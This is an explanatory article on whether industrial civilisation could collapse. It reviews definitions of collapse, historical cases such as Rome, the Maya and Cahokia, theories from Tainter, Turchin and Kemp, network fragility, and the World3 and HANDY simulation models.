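# Could industrial civilisation collapse? The historical evidence and the arguments

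## What counts as collapse

Societal collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of a society's political, economic and technical organisation, with or without mass death. Archaeologists and historians have studied it mostly in ancient societies, such as the Western Roman Empire and the Maya cities of Central America. More recently, researchers have asked whether something similar could happen to industrial civilisation, the worldwide system of mechanised farming, power grids, factories, shipping and government on which some eight billion people now depend. They want to know how likely a collapse is, how much people would lose, and whether the survivors would rebuild.

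Forecasts of collapse differ widely, partly because forecasters use the word for events of very different severity. *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse* (Cumming and Peterson, 2017) collects examples of what other researchers have called collapses. Detroit lost 60 per cent of its population in 60 years. The Maya lowlands of Guatemala lost more than 90 per cent in about a century. In the crash of 2008, imports and exports fell by more than 10 per cent in over nine-tenths of the OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies. Forecasters who expect the same future may therefore call collapse fairly likely if they have 2008 in mind, or rare if they have the Maya lowlands in mind.

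### Definitions

Most later writers start from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), which says a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity means the number of specialised roles, institutions and links between them. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023) lists the signs archaeologists use to recognise complexity, including social ranks, specialised occupations, central control, monuments, long-distance trade and a single government over a wide territory. When most of these disappear or shrink sharply, the society has collapsed by Tainter's definition.

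Tainter attached conditions, which Middleton (2017), in *Introducing Collapse*, quotes at length. "Rapid" means within a few decades. "Established" means that the society had held its level of complexity, or had been building towards it, for more than one or two generations. The break-up of the Carolingian Empire, which Charlemagne's family ruled in early medieval western Europe, fails this condition, and Tainter called it an unsuccessful attempt at empire building. Collapse in this sense is a political process. Deaths may follow from it, but they are not part of the definition. (Tainter's explanation of why societies lose complexity is a separate matter, and one can accept the definition without it.)

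The geographer Jared Diamond, in *Collapse* (2005), widened the term to cover a drastic fall in population, complexity, or both, over a considerable area and for a long time. Middleton reads Diamond as treating depopulation as central, though the definition requires only one of the two. A plague that killed half a country but left its courts, taxes and markets running could count as collapse under Diamond's definition, if the population stayed low for long enough, but not under Tainter's. Diamond conceded that any threshold for "drastic" is arbitrary.

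Cumming and Peterson tried to define collapse in measurable terms. They dropped complexity as a criterion, which they regard as often unmeasurable, and set four conditions: the system loses its identity (its key actors, parts and interactions disappear), this happens within about 25 years, the losses are substantial, and the effects last longer than a generation. Detroit's slow depopulation and the century-long Maya decline would probably both fail the 25-year test, which suggests that other authors had been using the word loosely.

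Neither approach separates a disaster from a deliberate change very well. Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*, observe that a worldwide switch to renewable energy by 2050 would seem to meet all four of Cumming and Peterson's conditions, since oil companies, refineries and tanker fleets would disappear quickly and permanently. To challenge Tainter, they cite his own account of the Byzantine Empire, which avoided collapse in the seventh century through a rapid loss of complexity, by drastically cutting its government. They propose defining collapse by function instead, as a pervasive, hard-to-reverse loss of a society's capacity to provide food, security and shelter.

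That definition is closer to what people fear when they ask about industrial civilisation, and it gives the technical systems their due weight. But it needs a baseline, so collapse has to be measured by what a society used to provide and no longer can. Middleton remarks, about a similar definition based on "socially intolerable" conditions, that Roman slave miners and the child miners of nineteenth-century Britain lived intolerably in societies that nobody describes as collapsing.

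These definitions mostly leave open whether the loss is permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki define civilisational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain today's global civilisation. They treat duration and reversibility as separate properties, so a collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable throughout. By recovery they mean regaining enough capacity for a viable civilised future, not necessarily restoring today's institutions or machines.

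### A ladder of severity

The events that writers call collapse, together with the milder and graver events on either side, fall into five levels.

| Level | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State termination | A particular state or dynasty ends | The Carolingian Empire breaks up, and most villagers go on farming |
| Regional collapse | One region loses its political, economic and technical organisation while others keep theirs | The Maya lowlands in the ninth century |
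| Global collapse | Most of the world loses most of its critical systems at the same time: industrial food, water, power, transport, communications and government | Hypothetical: a war wrecks power grids and ports on every continent, and they stay out of use for decades |
| Unrecovered collapse | People survive a global collapse but never rebuild industrial civilisation | Hypothetical: their descendants farm with hand tools until the species dies out, hundreds of thousands of years later |
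| Extinction | No living member of *Homo sapiens* remains | Hypothetical: a disease reaches every inhabited place, remote islands included, and kills everyone |

Evidence about one level is a poor guide to the next, for a different reason at each step. Steel, Belotti and colleagues stress that a central government is only one of the systems in a society. Harvests and markets can continue after it falls, so we can't count collapses by counting fallen dynasties.

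It is harder to reason about how collapse could spread from a region to the world, because all the cases that historians and archaeologists have studied were local. In *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022) distinguish three scenarios. The first is local collapse, for which they mention the Syrian civil war as a suggested example. The second is a "broken world" in which many cities and some nations have failed and the rest function badly. The third is global collapse, in which people have virtually abandoned every large city and no nation state still works. (This is more extreme than the condition in the table.) They accept that any account of how local failures would spread to the whole world is somewhat speculative. Neighbours can help by sending food and taking in refugees, but the refugees and the lost trade can also destabilise them.

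Whether a global collapse would be permanent is a separate question. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by a given date does not prove permanence. Anyone arguing that civilisation would never recover has to show why no later generation could rebuild, and the scale of the initial destruction does not explain that. Extinction also needs its own argument, because people live scattered over the planet and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so a catastrophe could kill billions and still leave survivors.

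The same paper puts the point as arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and *Q* the probability, given that catastrophe, of avoiding every permanent outcome (extinction, irreversible collapse, or a permanent loss of human control over the future). The probability of reaching a permanent outcome by way of the catastrophe is then

*p* × (1 − *Q*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10 per cent. The product is then 0.5 per cent if *Q* is 95 per cent, and 5 per cent if *Q* is 50 per cent. Two people who agree about the risk of the catastrophe can therefore differ tenfold about the risk of a permanent loss. The two stages don't have to be independent for the formula to hold, provided *Q* describes the world as the catastrophe would leave it. A cause that does more damage will usually lower *Q*.

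### Resistance and recovery

On a graph of a society's population over time, a shock appears as a drop from a level line to a lowest point, followed by a climb. The shallower the drop, the greater the society's resistance. Its recovery is how far and how fast the population climbs back. Resilience combines resistance and recovery. One could graph grain harvests or electricity supply in the same way, and for industrial civilisation these may matter as much as population.

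Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, measured such curves for 154 downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. No census covers prehistory, so they used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough index of how many people were active there. They took three readings from each downturn: the level at its start (*b*), at its lowest point (*x*) and at its end (*e*). Where *b* is positive and *x* lies below it, their two scores are

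resistance = 1 − 2(*b* − *x*) / (*b* + (*b* − *x*))

recovery = 2(*b* − *x*) / ((*b* − *x*) + |*b* − *e*|) − 1.

They call the second score "resilience", but it measures only recovery. A population that falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 100 has a resistance of 0.33 and a recovery score of 1, the maximum. One that falls from 100 to 80 and stays there has a resistance of 0.67 and a recovery score of 0. Which population did better depends on whether one compares them a year after the shock or two centuries after it.

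In the actual data the median recovery score was 0.64, equivalent to regaining a little under four-fifths of the loss. In 86 per cent of the downturns the index was still below its starting level at the end, often because another downturn had begun. The median downturn lasted 98 years, far longer than the few decades that Tainter allows, though many reached their lowest point much sooner. These figures are a limited guide to collapse because the recovery formula has no term for time, so it measures how far a population recovered but not how fast. Counts of dated remains also don't measure changes in government, law or trade, and some of the 154 downturns affected foragers, who had no state.

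The distinction between withstanding a shock and recovering from it matters for the modern case because a society that is good at one may well be bad at the other. Wealth, stored food and trained engineers let an industrial country absorb shocks that would have ruined a Bronze Age kingdom. But if a shock were large enough to stop the factories that make spare parts for other factories, recovery might be much harder than it would be for a society of farmers and smiths.

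### Collapse or transformation

Some archaeologists think the word collapse misdescribes most of the famous cases it is applied to. Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee gathered their arguments in *Questioning Collapse* (2009), a volume of essays written largely against Diamond. Diamond's hostile review quoted its thesis that "human resilience is the rule rather than the exception" (quotation reprinted in iMediaEthics, *Nature responds to charge that Jared Diamond's book review had undisclosed conflict*). In *From the Editors of Questioning Collapse*, McAnany, Yoffee and colleagues (2010) replied that many people survived these episodes, and some flourished, under changed political and cultural circumstances. They accuse Diamond of confusing profound social change with biological extinction, and say much other writing on the subject does the same.

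Much of this is right. Yoffee and the archaeologist George Cowgill had already urged their colleagues to distinguish between state, society and civilisation, and Middleton applies the advice to the standard examples. The western Roman government fell in the fifth century, but people went on using and reworking Roman law, language and religion. Maya people outlived the Maya kingdoms and are alive today. Many archaeologists also think that the elite lost most, or at least most visibly, while the peasants who made up most of the population lost least. Citing these cases as proof that whole peoples vanish is a misreading.

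The two sides disagree partly because they define collapse differently, however. McAnany and Yoffee follow the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt in defining it as the "complete end" of a political system and its surrounding civilisation, while Diamond meant a drastic decrease. Organikos' *Resilience, or Failure?* (2011) noted that showing complete ends are rare does not show that drastic decreases are rare. For example, a language can survive in a region that has lost most of its inhabitants.

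It is better to measure political breakdown and material loss separately, because each can occur without the other. The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, but the medieval states survived. An empire can also break into smaller kingdoms while its farmers eat as well as before. Material loss needs careful measurement, because the figure of more than 90 per cent for the Maya lowlands comes from Diamond, one of the parties to the dispute, and an abandoned site may only mean that its people moved to the next valley. But the extent of the loss is still an empirical question about numbers of people, diets, houses and trade goods, and showing that a culture survived does not settle it.

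There is also reason to be cautious about taking comfort from the ancient record, because the peasants who survived the fall of their rulers mostly grew their own food. Most people in industrial countries buy food that depends on fuel, fertiliser, electricity and transport. A reorganisation that left a Maya farmer's field untouched could cut off a modern city's food supply.

### What each kind of evidence can show

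Theories of collapse propose mechanisms, which researchers then have to check against cases. Simulation models show what follows from stated assumptions about population and resources, but not whether those assumptions are true. Ancient cases are the only collapses that researchers can follow from beginning to end, sometimes over centuries, but all of them were regional and none involved a power grid. Statistics on hundreds of past societies can show whether states grow more fragile with age, but they mostly record when states ended, so they reveal little about how much ordinary people lost.

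Measured shocks such as plagues, bombing campaigns and modern state failures give the best figures on recovery. In most of them, unharmed neighbours could trade, lend or send aid, which a global collapse would largely rule out. Studies of present supply systems can locate chokepoints, meaning suppliers, places or materials that an industry needs and cannot quickly replace, but it is hard to predict how well people would work around them. Scenario analysis tests whether survivors could feed themselves and rebuild after a specified loss, but does not estimate how probable that loss is. Forecasts give probabilities, but these rest on judgement and cannot be scored against past global collapses because there have been none.

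## Theories of why complex societies break down

Most explanations attribute a particular collapse to a disaster shortly before it, such as a drought, an invasion or a revolt. Sabin Roman objects that societies face such disasters throughout their existence. Earthquakes had struck Minoan Crete before, barbarians had attacked the Roman frontier many times, and the Maya cities had always competed with one another. Class conflict is just as constant. Earlier shortages and wars usually left a society more complex, because people responded with new offices, technologies or armies. Anyone who blames a collapse on the last invasion therefore has to explain why earlier invasions did not cause one.

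Shocks of the same kind vary in size, and a state may collapse simply because a very large one hits it, even if it has not been declining. If a state has a constant 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed by a shock, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and after 300 years it is in no more danger than a new state.

Most theorists of collapse find this incomplete. They think something builds up inside a society and makes it more vulnerable to collapse, but they disagree about what it is.

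### Tainter: the rising cost of solving problems

Tainter (1988), in *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, treats societies as organisations for solving problems. When harvests fail or neighbours attack, a government adds officials, canals or soldiers, all of which take energy and labour to maintain. People first try the solutions that are most general and need the fewest resources. Later problems call for solutions that need more resources but often only restore the food supply or safety that people had before. The benefit from each extra unit of resources, which Tainter calls the marginal return, therefore falls.

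A small example with made-up numbers shows where this leads. Each new layer of government costs more than the one before and brings less.

| Layers | Cost of newest layer | Benefit of newest layer | Total cost | Total benefit | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 22 | 70 | 48 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 | 37 | 90 | 53 |
| 4 | 19 | 12 | 56 | 102 | 46 |
| 5 | 24 | 6 | 80 | 108 | 28 |

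The marginal return falls from 4 units of benefit per unit of cost at the first layer of complexity to 0.25 at the fifth. The surplus grows until the third layer and then shrinks, and with five layers it is smaller than with one. At that point shedding complexity becomes attractive. Taxes rise while roads and irrigation decay, so provinces, nobles and peasants have reason to break away or stop cooperating. Tainter says that overtaxed peasants in the later Roman and Byzantine empires put up little resistance to invaders.

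The table also shows how Tainter would explain the timing. Suppose an invasion takes 40 units to repel. A society with three layers has enough surplus to do this, but a society with five does not. A society with one layer also has too little, which is a reason to add layers. Rome withstood major military disasters in its war against the Carthaginian general Hannibal in the late third century BC, when its conquests were still very profitable. Later wars cost more than they brought in, and the government debased its silver coinage to cover the gap. Tainter argues that by then a calamity the younger state might have survived could ruin it, and that if Germanic tribes had not toppled Rome, Arabs, Mongols or Turks would have done so.

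Tainter argues that a government would add the fourth layer, which costs 19 units and brings 12, because new problems keep arriving and a society cannot stop at the third. The people who order the new layer are also often not the people who pay for it.

There is good evidence that marginal returns fall in modern societies too. Roman reports that the United States needed twice as many scientists and engineers, and three times the investment, to produce as many patent applications in 1958 as in 1946. The efficiency of drug research fell by a factor of 100 between 1950 and 2010. But industrial countries grew much richer over those decades. In the table, too, marginal returns are falling at the second layer while the surplus is still growing. Tainter considers a society vulnerable once marginal returns begin to decline, which looks too early. The danger begins when the surplus shrinks, but there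 is no agreed way to measure the total benefit of a country's courts, schools and army.

A society can also postpone the problem by finding more energy. Tainter (1996) concluded in *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* that problem-solving systems eventually need growing energy subsidies or they collapse. Ancient empires got this extra energy mostly by conquest, while industrial countries have burned coal, oil and gas. A government can sometimes simplify deliberately instead, as the Byzantine Empire did in the seventh century. Complexity therefore does not always lead to collapse, but falling returns make a society more fragile if it can neither find more energy nor simplify.

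### Turchin: wages, rival elites and public finances

Peter Turchin's structural-demographic theory, which builds on the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work on revolutions, attributes breakdown to growing strains between workers, elites and the state. When the population grows faster than the demand for labour, wages fall. Landowners and employers profit from cheap labour, so the number of wealthy families rises. More people then expect high office, but the number of offices does not keep pace. Some of the disappointed candidates turn against the government and find followers among the poor. Meanwhile, the state spends more on its army and on jobs for the elite, and the rich resist paying for it. If the government can no longer pay its soldiers, it may fall to a rebellion it would once have put down.

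Turchin's mathematical versions of the theory multiply these pressures. If popular distress, competition among elites and fiscal strain all double, the combined pressure rises eightfold. If the first two double but fiscal strain halves, it only doubles. This helps explain why poverty alone seldom brings down a government. The theory also answers the objection about timing, because class conflict may be permanent while the three pressures peak together only occasionally. Roman accepts that this theory, like Tainter's, avoids the objection, since both describe feedbacks that make a society steadily more vulnerable.

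However, Turchin and others developed the theory to explain rebellions and revolutions, which end a state far more often than they cause a collapse. The French monarchy fell after 1789, but within fifteen years Napoleon was running a more centralised administration than the kings had. Civil wars also kill or impoverish part of the surplus elite, which lowers the pressure and lets a new state form. The theory therefore applies mainly to state termination. To cover the collapse of an industrial country, it would also have to explain how a political crisis could permanently stop the power stations and the food supply.

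### Kemp: inequality and extraction

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies global risks at the University of Cambridge, puts inequality at the centre of his explanation of collapse. He uses "Goliath" to mean a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control their energy and labour. Rulers do this by controlling decisions, vital resources, violence and information. Stephen Harold Riggins's review of the book in *Peace Magazine* (2026) summarises how such hierarchies arose. Grain is easy to find and store, and therefore easy to seize. Metal weapons were hard to make, so a small elite could monopolise them, and farmers could not walk away from a bully as easily as foragers could.

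Each form of power then helps its holders gain more of the others. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, Kemp described settlements that began as egalitarian, grew more unequal and hierarchical, and often became unstable once inequality was high. His argument resembles Tainter's, and Kemp titled his chapter in the essay collection *How Worlds Collapse* "Diminishing Returns on Extraction". But Tainter expects the costs of complexity to rise under any government, fair or unfair, while Kemp blames an elite that takes more and more from people who have less and less reason to support it.

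Kemp opens the book with Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids on the Mississippi that held 10,000 to 15,000 people between about 1050 and 1100. Maize had reached the area only around 900. One of the city's mounds contains 272 burials, many of them human sacrifices. One grave held 53 women, nearly all aged 15 to 25. Two men lay in lavish graves, one with a blanket of 20,000 shell beads. A few decades later, a farming complex that fed the city was abandoned, a palisade was built around the city's centre, and residents began to leave. The population halved within fifty years, and just over a century after that the city and the surrounding region were empty.

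The graves are strong evidence of extreme inequality, but they are weaker evidence that inequality emptied the city, because it could have come first without being the cause. Testing the idea would mean comparing Cahokia with equally unequal places that lasted. The Roman Empire is a difficult case for Kemp because it held together for centuries, although he estimates that it enslaved 100 to 200 million people during its existence. He could reply that the harm comes from rising inequality, or that it accumulates slowly. Either reply would answer Sabin Roman's objection about class conflict, but supporting it would require measurements of inequality over time.

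Kemp sees Cahokia as part of a wider pattern. According to the Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality*, a summary of a talk he gave, rising inequality weakened social resilience before every major collapse, ancient and modern. *The People's History of Collapse*, written by a blogger who read widely in the literature, reaches similar conclusions and adds that democratic participation makes societies more resilient. This support is only partly independent, because Kemp and the blogger both draw on Seshat, a large databank of past societies. Kemp also compiled his own dataset of more than 300 states, which can test the claim better than single cases.

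Riggins is more critical. He thinks Kemp "surely" exaggerates the harm done by inequality and has little to say about the cultural creations that give life meaning. He also doubts that one theory can explain both fast and slow collapses. This doubt is less serious than it sounds, since a weakness that builds slowly can end in a quick fall. By Kemp's account, a small uprising grew until it ended China's Han dynasty within five years.

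Riggins's complaint about the present day is harder to answer. Kemp writes that "the modern world is simply an intensification of the past", and Riggins says Kemp contradicts this elsewhere. Kemp's figures do show an intensification in energy use, from about 4,000 calories a day for all purposes for an ice-age forager in Europe to about 230,000 for a modern European. But the people of Cahokia could leave the city and farm somewhere else. Most people in an industrial country have no similar option, so inequality would have to damage their society in some other way, perhaps through revolt, tax evasion or the capture of government by the rich.

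### Network fragility

The theories above blame weaknesses in governments and elites, but even a fair and well-run society could be fragile if too many of its parts depended on one another. In *Globalization and Fragility*, Centeno, Callahan and colleagues describe a complex society as a system made of other systems, such as finance, farming, water, energy and transport, each of which adds to its fragility.

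Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, gives the basic arithmetic. If a system needs all of its *N* components, and component *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the probability that the whole system fails is

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ), with *n* = *N*.

If an industry needs 100 inputs, each available 99 per cent of the time and failing independently, all 100 are available together only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If every input has a second, independent supplier that is equally reliable, both suppliers are out of action only 0.01 per cent of the time. Each input is then available 99.99 per cent of the time, and all 100 together 99 per cent. The second supplier adds nothing if it always fails at the same time as the first.

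| Suppliers of each input | Time when all 100 inputs are available |
|---|---|
| One | 37% |
| Two, failing independently | 99% |
| Two, sharing a cause for a tenth of each one's failures | 90% |
| Two, always failing together | 37% |

The third row matters most in practice. Even a modest amount of correlated failure makes interruptions about ten times as common as they would be with fully independent suppliers.

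When failures of different inputs are correlated, interruptions are rarer but more inputs fail at once. If all 100 inputs had one supplier each and failed at exactly the same moments, the industry would have everything it needed 99 per cent of the time and nothing for the remaining 1 per cent. This carries a greater risk of collapse than scattered failures, because people can restore a single missing input with the help of everything that still works.

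The calculation assumes that an input is essential from the moment it goes missing, which is rarely true. An input that is unavailable 1 per cent of the time is missing for under four days a year, and a week's stock in a warehouse may cover that. Manheim gives the example of carmakers that had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but discovered in 2011 that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami in Japan had shut down. The factory was a hidden chokepoint, but its loss was not critical, because a car runs equally well in another colour. Manheim also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, in which 12 to 13 per cent of the firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further back. Such overlap is common, but it is much less clear how often the shared supplier is irreplaceable.

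Buying from different firms does not protect against a flaw in a method they all use. Spectre, a group of related security flaws, affected every processor that used a common technique for guessing which instructions it would need next, whoever made it. Competition tends to encourage this uniformity. A firm that goes bankrupt can lose no more than its own value, while its customers and their customers may lose far more, so it has little reason to pay for as much spare capacity as would be worthwhile for society.

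Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, argue that crises in different systems are increasingly likely to strike together. They attribute this to the growing scale of the economy relative to natural resources, denser and faster connections, and the spread of similar technologies and institutions. In their account, stresses build slowly until they exceed what a system can cope with. The system then changes abruptly, and the disruption spreads through its connections to other systems.

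Homer-Dixon and colleagues' main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Easy credit had boosted economic growth and demand for oil, while cheap oil had made distant American suburbs affordable. Between January and June the price of oil rose from $90 to nearly $150 a barrel. They suggest that once petrol passed $4 a gallon in June, many commuters with precarious finances could no longer afford their homes. Defaults soared, securities backed by their mortgages lost value, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September. World trade then fell.

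The connection between oil and credit is plausible, but expensive petrol probably worsened a crisis that had already begun. Another investment bank, Bear Stearns, had needed a rescue in March. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on the trigger. Central banks halted the crisis with the largest coordinated intervention in history, which relied on the same kind of international connections that had spread the panic. Homer-Dixon and colleagues accept that such connections can help with repairs, but they worry that in a sufficiently connected world no large region would escape the damage and be able to help the rest.

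They also consider the optimists' objection that crises prompt people to innovate and that science has improved our ability to foresee trouble. They reply that humanity is in a race between its problems and its ability to solve them, and that markets respond poorly to problems such as climate change, where nobody owns what is at risk. This is a fair reason not to count on innovation, but it does not show whether the problems are outpacing our ability to solve them.

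Manheim hypothesises that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, society will become more fragile until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. For this to happen, people must depend on complex systems that they can no longer replace with simpler ones, and failures in those systems must spread or share a cause. Failures must also be rare, because frequent ones would expose the danger early. Moderate spending on safety, by contrast, can postpone a breakdown until the systems have become much harder to rebuild.

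The word "indefinitely" makes part of the hypothesis too easy to satisfy, because even a constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a year leaves less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding collapse for 5,000 years. The distinctive claim is that the hazard rises as technology develops. Manheim says this would be refuted if new technology favoured robustness in every critical system, if resources became so abundant that spare capacity cost almost nothing, or if engineers learned to foresee nearly all failures.

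Computer networks already partly achieve the first of these. Individual machines fail all the time, but engineers designed the networks to keep working when this happens. Manheim replies that such designs protect against the faults their designers expected. A network that can route around any broken machine may still fail if every machine has the same flaw.

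## Simulation models of overshoot and recovery

A society can also break down by using up the resources it depends on. The danger arises when the effects of overuse appear long after it begins, because people keep expanding beyond the level they can sustain. Ecologists call this overshoot. Scarcity alone need not cause a collapse, since people could cut back a little each year as supplies shrink.

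Suppose a country can harvest 100 units of grain a year and has another 300 in its stores. Its people eat 80 units this year, and their consumption grows by 5 per cent a year. Consumption passes 100 units after five years, but nobody goes hungry, because the stores cover the gap. The stores run out after fifteen years, when people want 166 units. Consumption then has to fall by 40 per cent, whereas without the stores it would have stopped growing at 100. If overuse has also exhausted the soil, the fall is larger.

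Roman traces the basic feedback to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a growing population leaves less food for each person, which eventually makes the population shrink. The economist Ester Boserup described an opposing feedback, in which a larger population invents better ways of producing food. Much of the dispute over simulation models is about how strong Boserup's feedback is.

### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

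*The Limits to Growth* (1972) presented World3, the best-known model of overshoot, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. World3 treats the world as a single region and calculates its population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Two feedbacks drive growth. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more factories allow more investment in factories. Limited farmland, dwindling resources and pollution's harm to health and crops work against growth.

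In the "standard run", or business as usual, the trends of the twentieth century continue. As the best resources run out, industry has to put more and more of its capital into extracting what is left. That leaves less for farming, health care and the replacement of worn-out factories, so industrial output and food production fall, and then the population falls too.

Doubling the resources does not prevent collapse, because production grows for longer and causes enough pollution to bring it about instead. The delay is also short, since resource use that grows by 4 per cent a year doubles in 18 years. The modellers concluded that removing one limit only lets growth continue until it reaches the next.

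Several researchers have compared the model's projections with later data. Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared four scenarios from the model's 2004 version with data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. A scenario scored a point on a variable if it came closest to the data, or tied for closest, and stayed within set margins of error (20 per cent for the variable's level, for example).

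| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Past trends continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Double resources | Twice the non-renewable resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Double resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline without collapse, as technology grows costly | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

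In Graham Turner's earlier comparisons, business as usual matched the data best. In Herrington's, the scenario with the most points does not end in collapse, though its lead is too small to mean much. Herrington notes that the scenarios hardly diverge before 2020. Business as usual gave a population 6 per cent below the real one, while double resources and comprehensive technology were each 5 per cent below, even though the three scenarios have very different futures.

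This is why a good match before the predicted turning point is weak evidence for the turning point. By Bayes' rule, new data change the odds of collapse according to the ratio

probability of the data if collapse is coming / probability of the data if it is not.

If we would expect nearly the same population in 2020 with or without a later collapse, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Someone who put the odds of collapse at one to four before seeing the figures should leave them about there. The match counts against models that got the past badly wrong, but many models of steady growth or gentle levelling off would also have fitted the figures.

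Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) refitted the model in *Recalibration of limits to growth*. They used a computer to adjust 35 of its parameters until the output came as close as possible to eight data series, most of them covering fifty years. The average error was 18 per cent lower than in the business-as-usual scenario. In the refitted model, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

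A better fit was to be expected with so many adjustable parameters, and some of the new values are odd. The time pollution takes to do its damage rose from 20 years to more than 110. The share of potential workers in the labour force rose from 75 to 102 per cent, which is impossible if taken literally. The fit for food and human welfare also got worse. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable. They regard the model's equations as valid only while the curves are rising, because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse.

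Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, reran the recalibrated model and found that industrial output should have slumped by 2025 at the latest, which it did not. Warm blames economic data distorted by the pandemic, and refitted one parameter, the initial stock of resources, to the world's production of motor vehicles. This raised the stock from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes and moved the peak of industrial output to about the present. Warm concedes that vehicle production so far is compatible with three different values for the initial stock.

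Warm also lists the peaks in earlier versions. Industrial output peaked around 2010 in the 1972 standard run, 2018 in the reference run of the model's technical handbook, 2020 in the version that Herrington used, and 2023 in the recalibration. The expected peak has therefore stayed close to the present for years. This is consistent with the idea that growth in the use of a finite stock must end, but it shows that the date depends on the size of the stock, which is still uncertain after half a century of data.

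Economists made the more basic objection that World3 contains no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so builders switch to other materials, scrap dealers recycle more and mining companies open poorer deposits. Robert Solow argued in 1973 that the same would happen with other resources as they became scarce, and that pollution would bring stricter regulation and higher taxes. Other critics thought the model underestimated human inventiveness.

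The modellers replied that even in scenarios with technical progress far above historical rates, output declined unless people also changed their priorities. Herrington adds that prices do not reflect the full social cost of pollution and depletion, and that fossil fuel subsidies, most of them indirect, amount to 6.4 per cent of world output.

This reply is more convincing for pollution, which markets handle poorly, than for scarcity, since a mine owner profits from charging more as the ore runs out. The modellers' results partly support the economists on technology, since they show a moderate decline instead of a collapse if progress is very fast. The comprehensive technology scenario assumes that pollution emissions fall by 48 per cent between 2000 and 2040, but carbon dioxide emissions were still rising when Herrington wrote.

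Critics have also shown that small changes to World3's parameters can alter its curves considerably. Turner repeated those changes and still got overshoot and collapse, and Nebel and colleagues got the same pattern in all their variations. So the pattern holds under these parameter changes, but this doesn't address Solow's objection to the equations.

### HANDY: inequality and depletion

World3 has no social classes. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, built a much smaller model that does, and it gives mathematical form to an idea close to Kemp's. It has four variables: commoners (*C*), elites (*E*), nature (*N*) and stored wealth (*W*). While there is enough wealth to pay everyone, they change each year as follows:

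change in *C* = (*b* − *d*₁)*C*

change in *E* = (*b* − *d*₂)*E*

change in *N* = *gN*(*M* − *N*) − *uCN*

change in *W* = *uCN* − *sC* − *ksE*

The first two equations calculate births minus deaths. In the third, nature regrows at a rate set by *g* towards a maximum *M*, while each commoner depletes it at a rate *u*. What the commoners extract becomes wealth. Each commoner consumes a subsistence amount *s*, and each member of the elite consumes *k* times as much without producing anything.

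This creates two feedbacks. In the first, more workers deplete nature faster, which eventually leaves less to extract, but stored wealth delays the shortage, as the grain did in the example above. In the second, the elite grows in number as long as there is wealth to consume, and its consumption leaves less for the workers who produce that wealth.

When wealth falls below a threshold, everyone's consumption drops in proportion. In most runs the birth rate is 3 per cent a year for both classes, and the death rate rises from 1 per cent for people with enough to eat to 7 per cent for people with nothing. Suppose *k* is 100 and wealth has fallen to half the threshold. Commoners get half of what they need, so their death rate is 4 per cent and their numbers shrink by 1 per cent a year. The elite still get fifty times subsistence, and their numbers grow by 2 per cent a year. The number of commoners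 starts to fall once wealth is below two-thirds of the threshold, but the number of elite falls only once wealth is below 1/150 of it.

In one run, nature could support 75,000 commoners indefinitely, and the elite starts at 0.001 people, since the model allows fractions. Growing at 2 per cent a year, the elite reaches about 20 people after 500 years and consumes as much as 2,000 commoners. If it kept growing at that rate, it would pass 1,000 people after 700 years and consume more than 75,000 commoners could. In the run, the commoners starve, production stops and the elite dies out after them, while nature recovers. Motesharrei and colleagues suggest the Maya as a possible example.

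Depletion can also cause collapse in a society without an elite. If each worker depletes nature at the rate that supports the largest lasting population, the population levels off smoothly. At 2.5 times that rate, it overshoots and then settles at a lower level. At four times, it goes through repeated booms and crashes, and at 5.5 times it collapses permanently.

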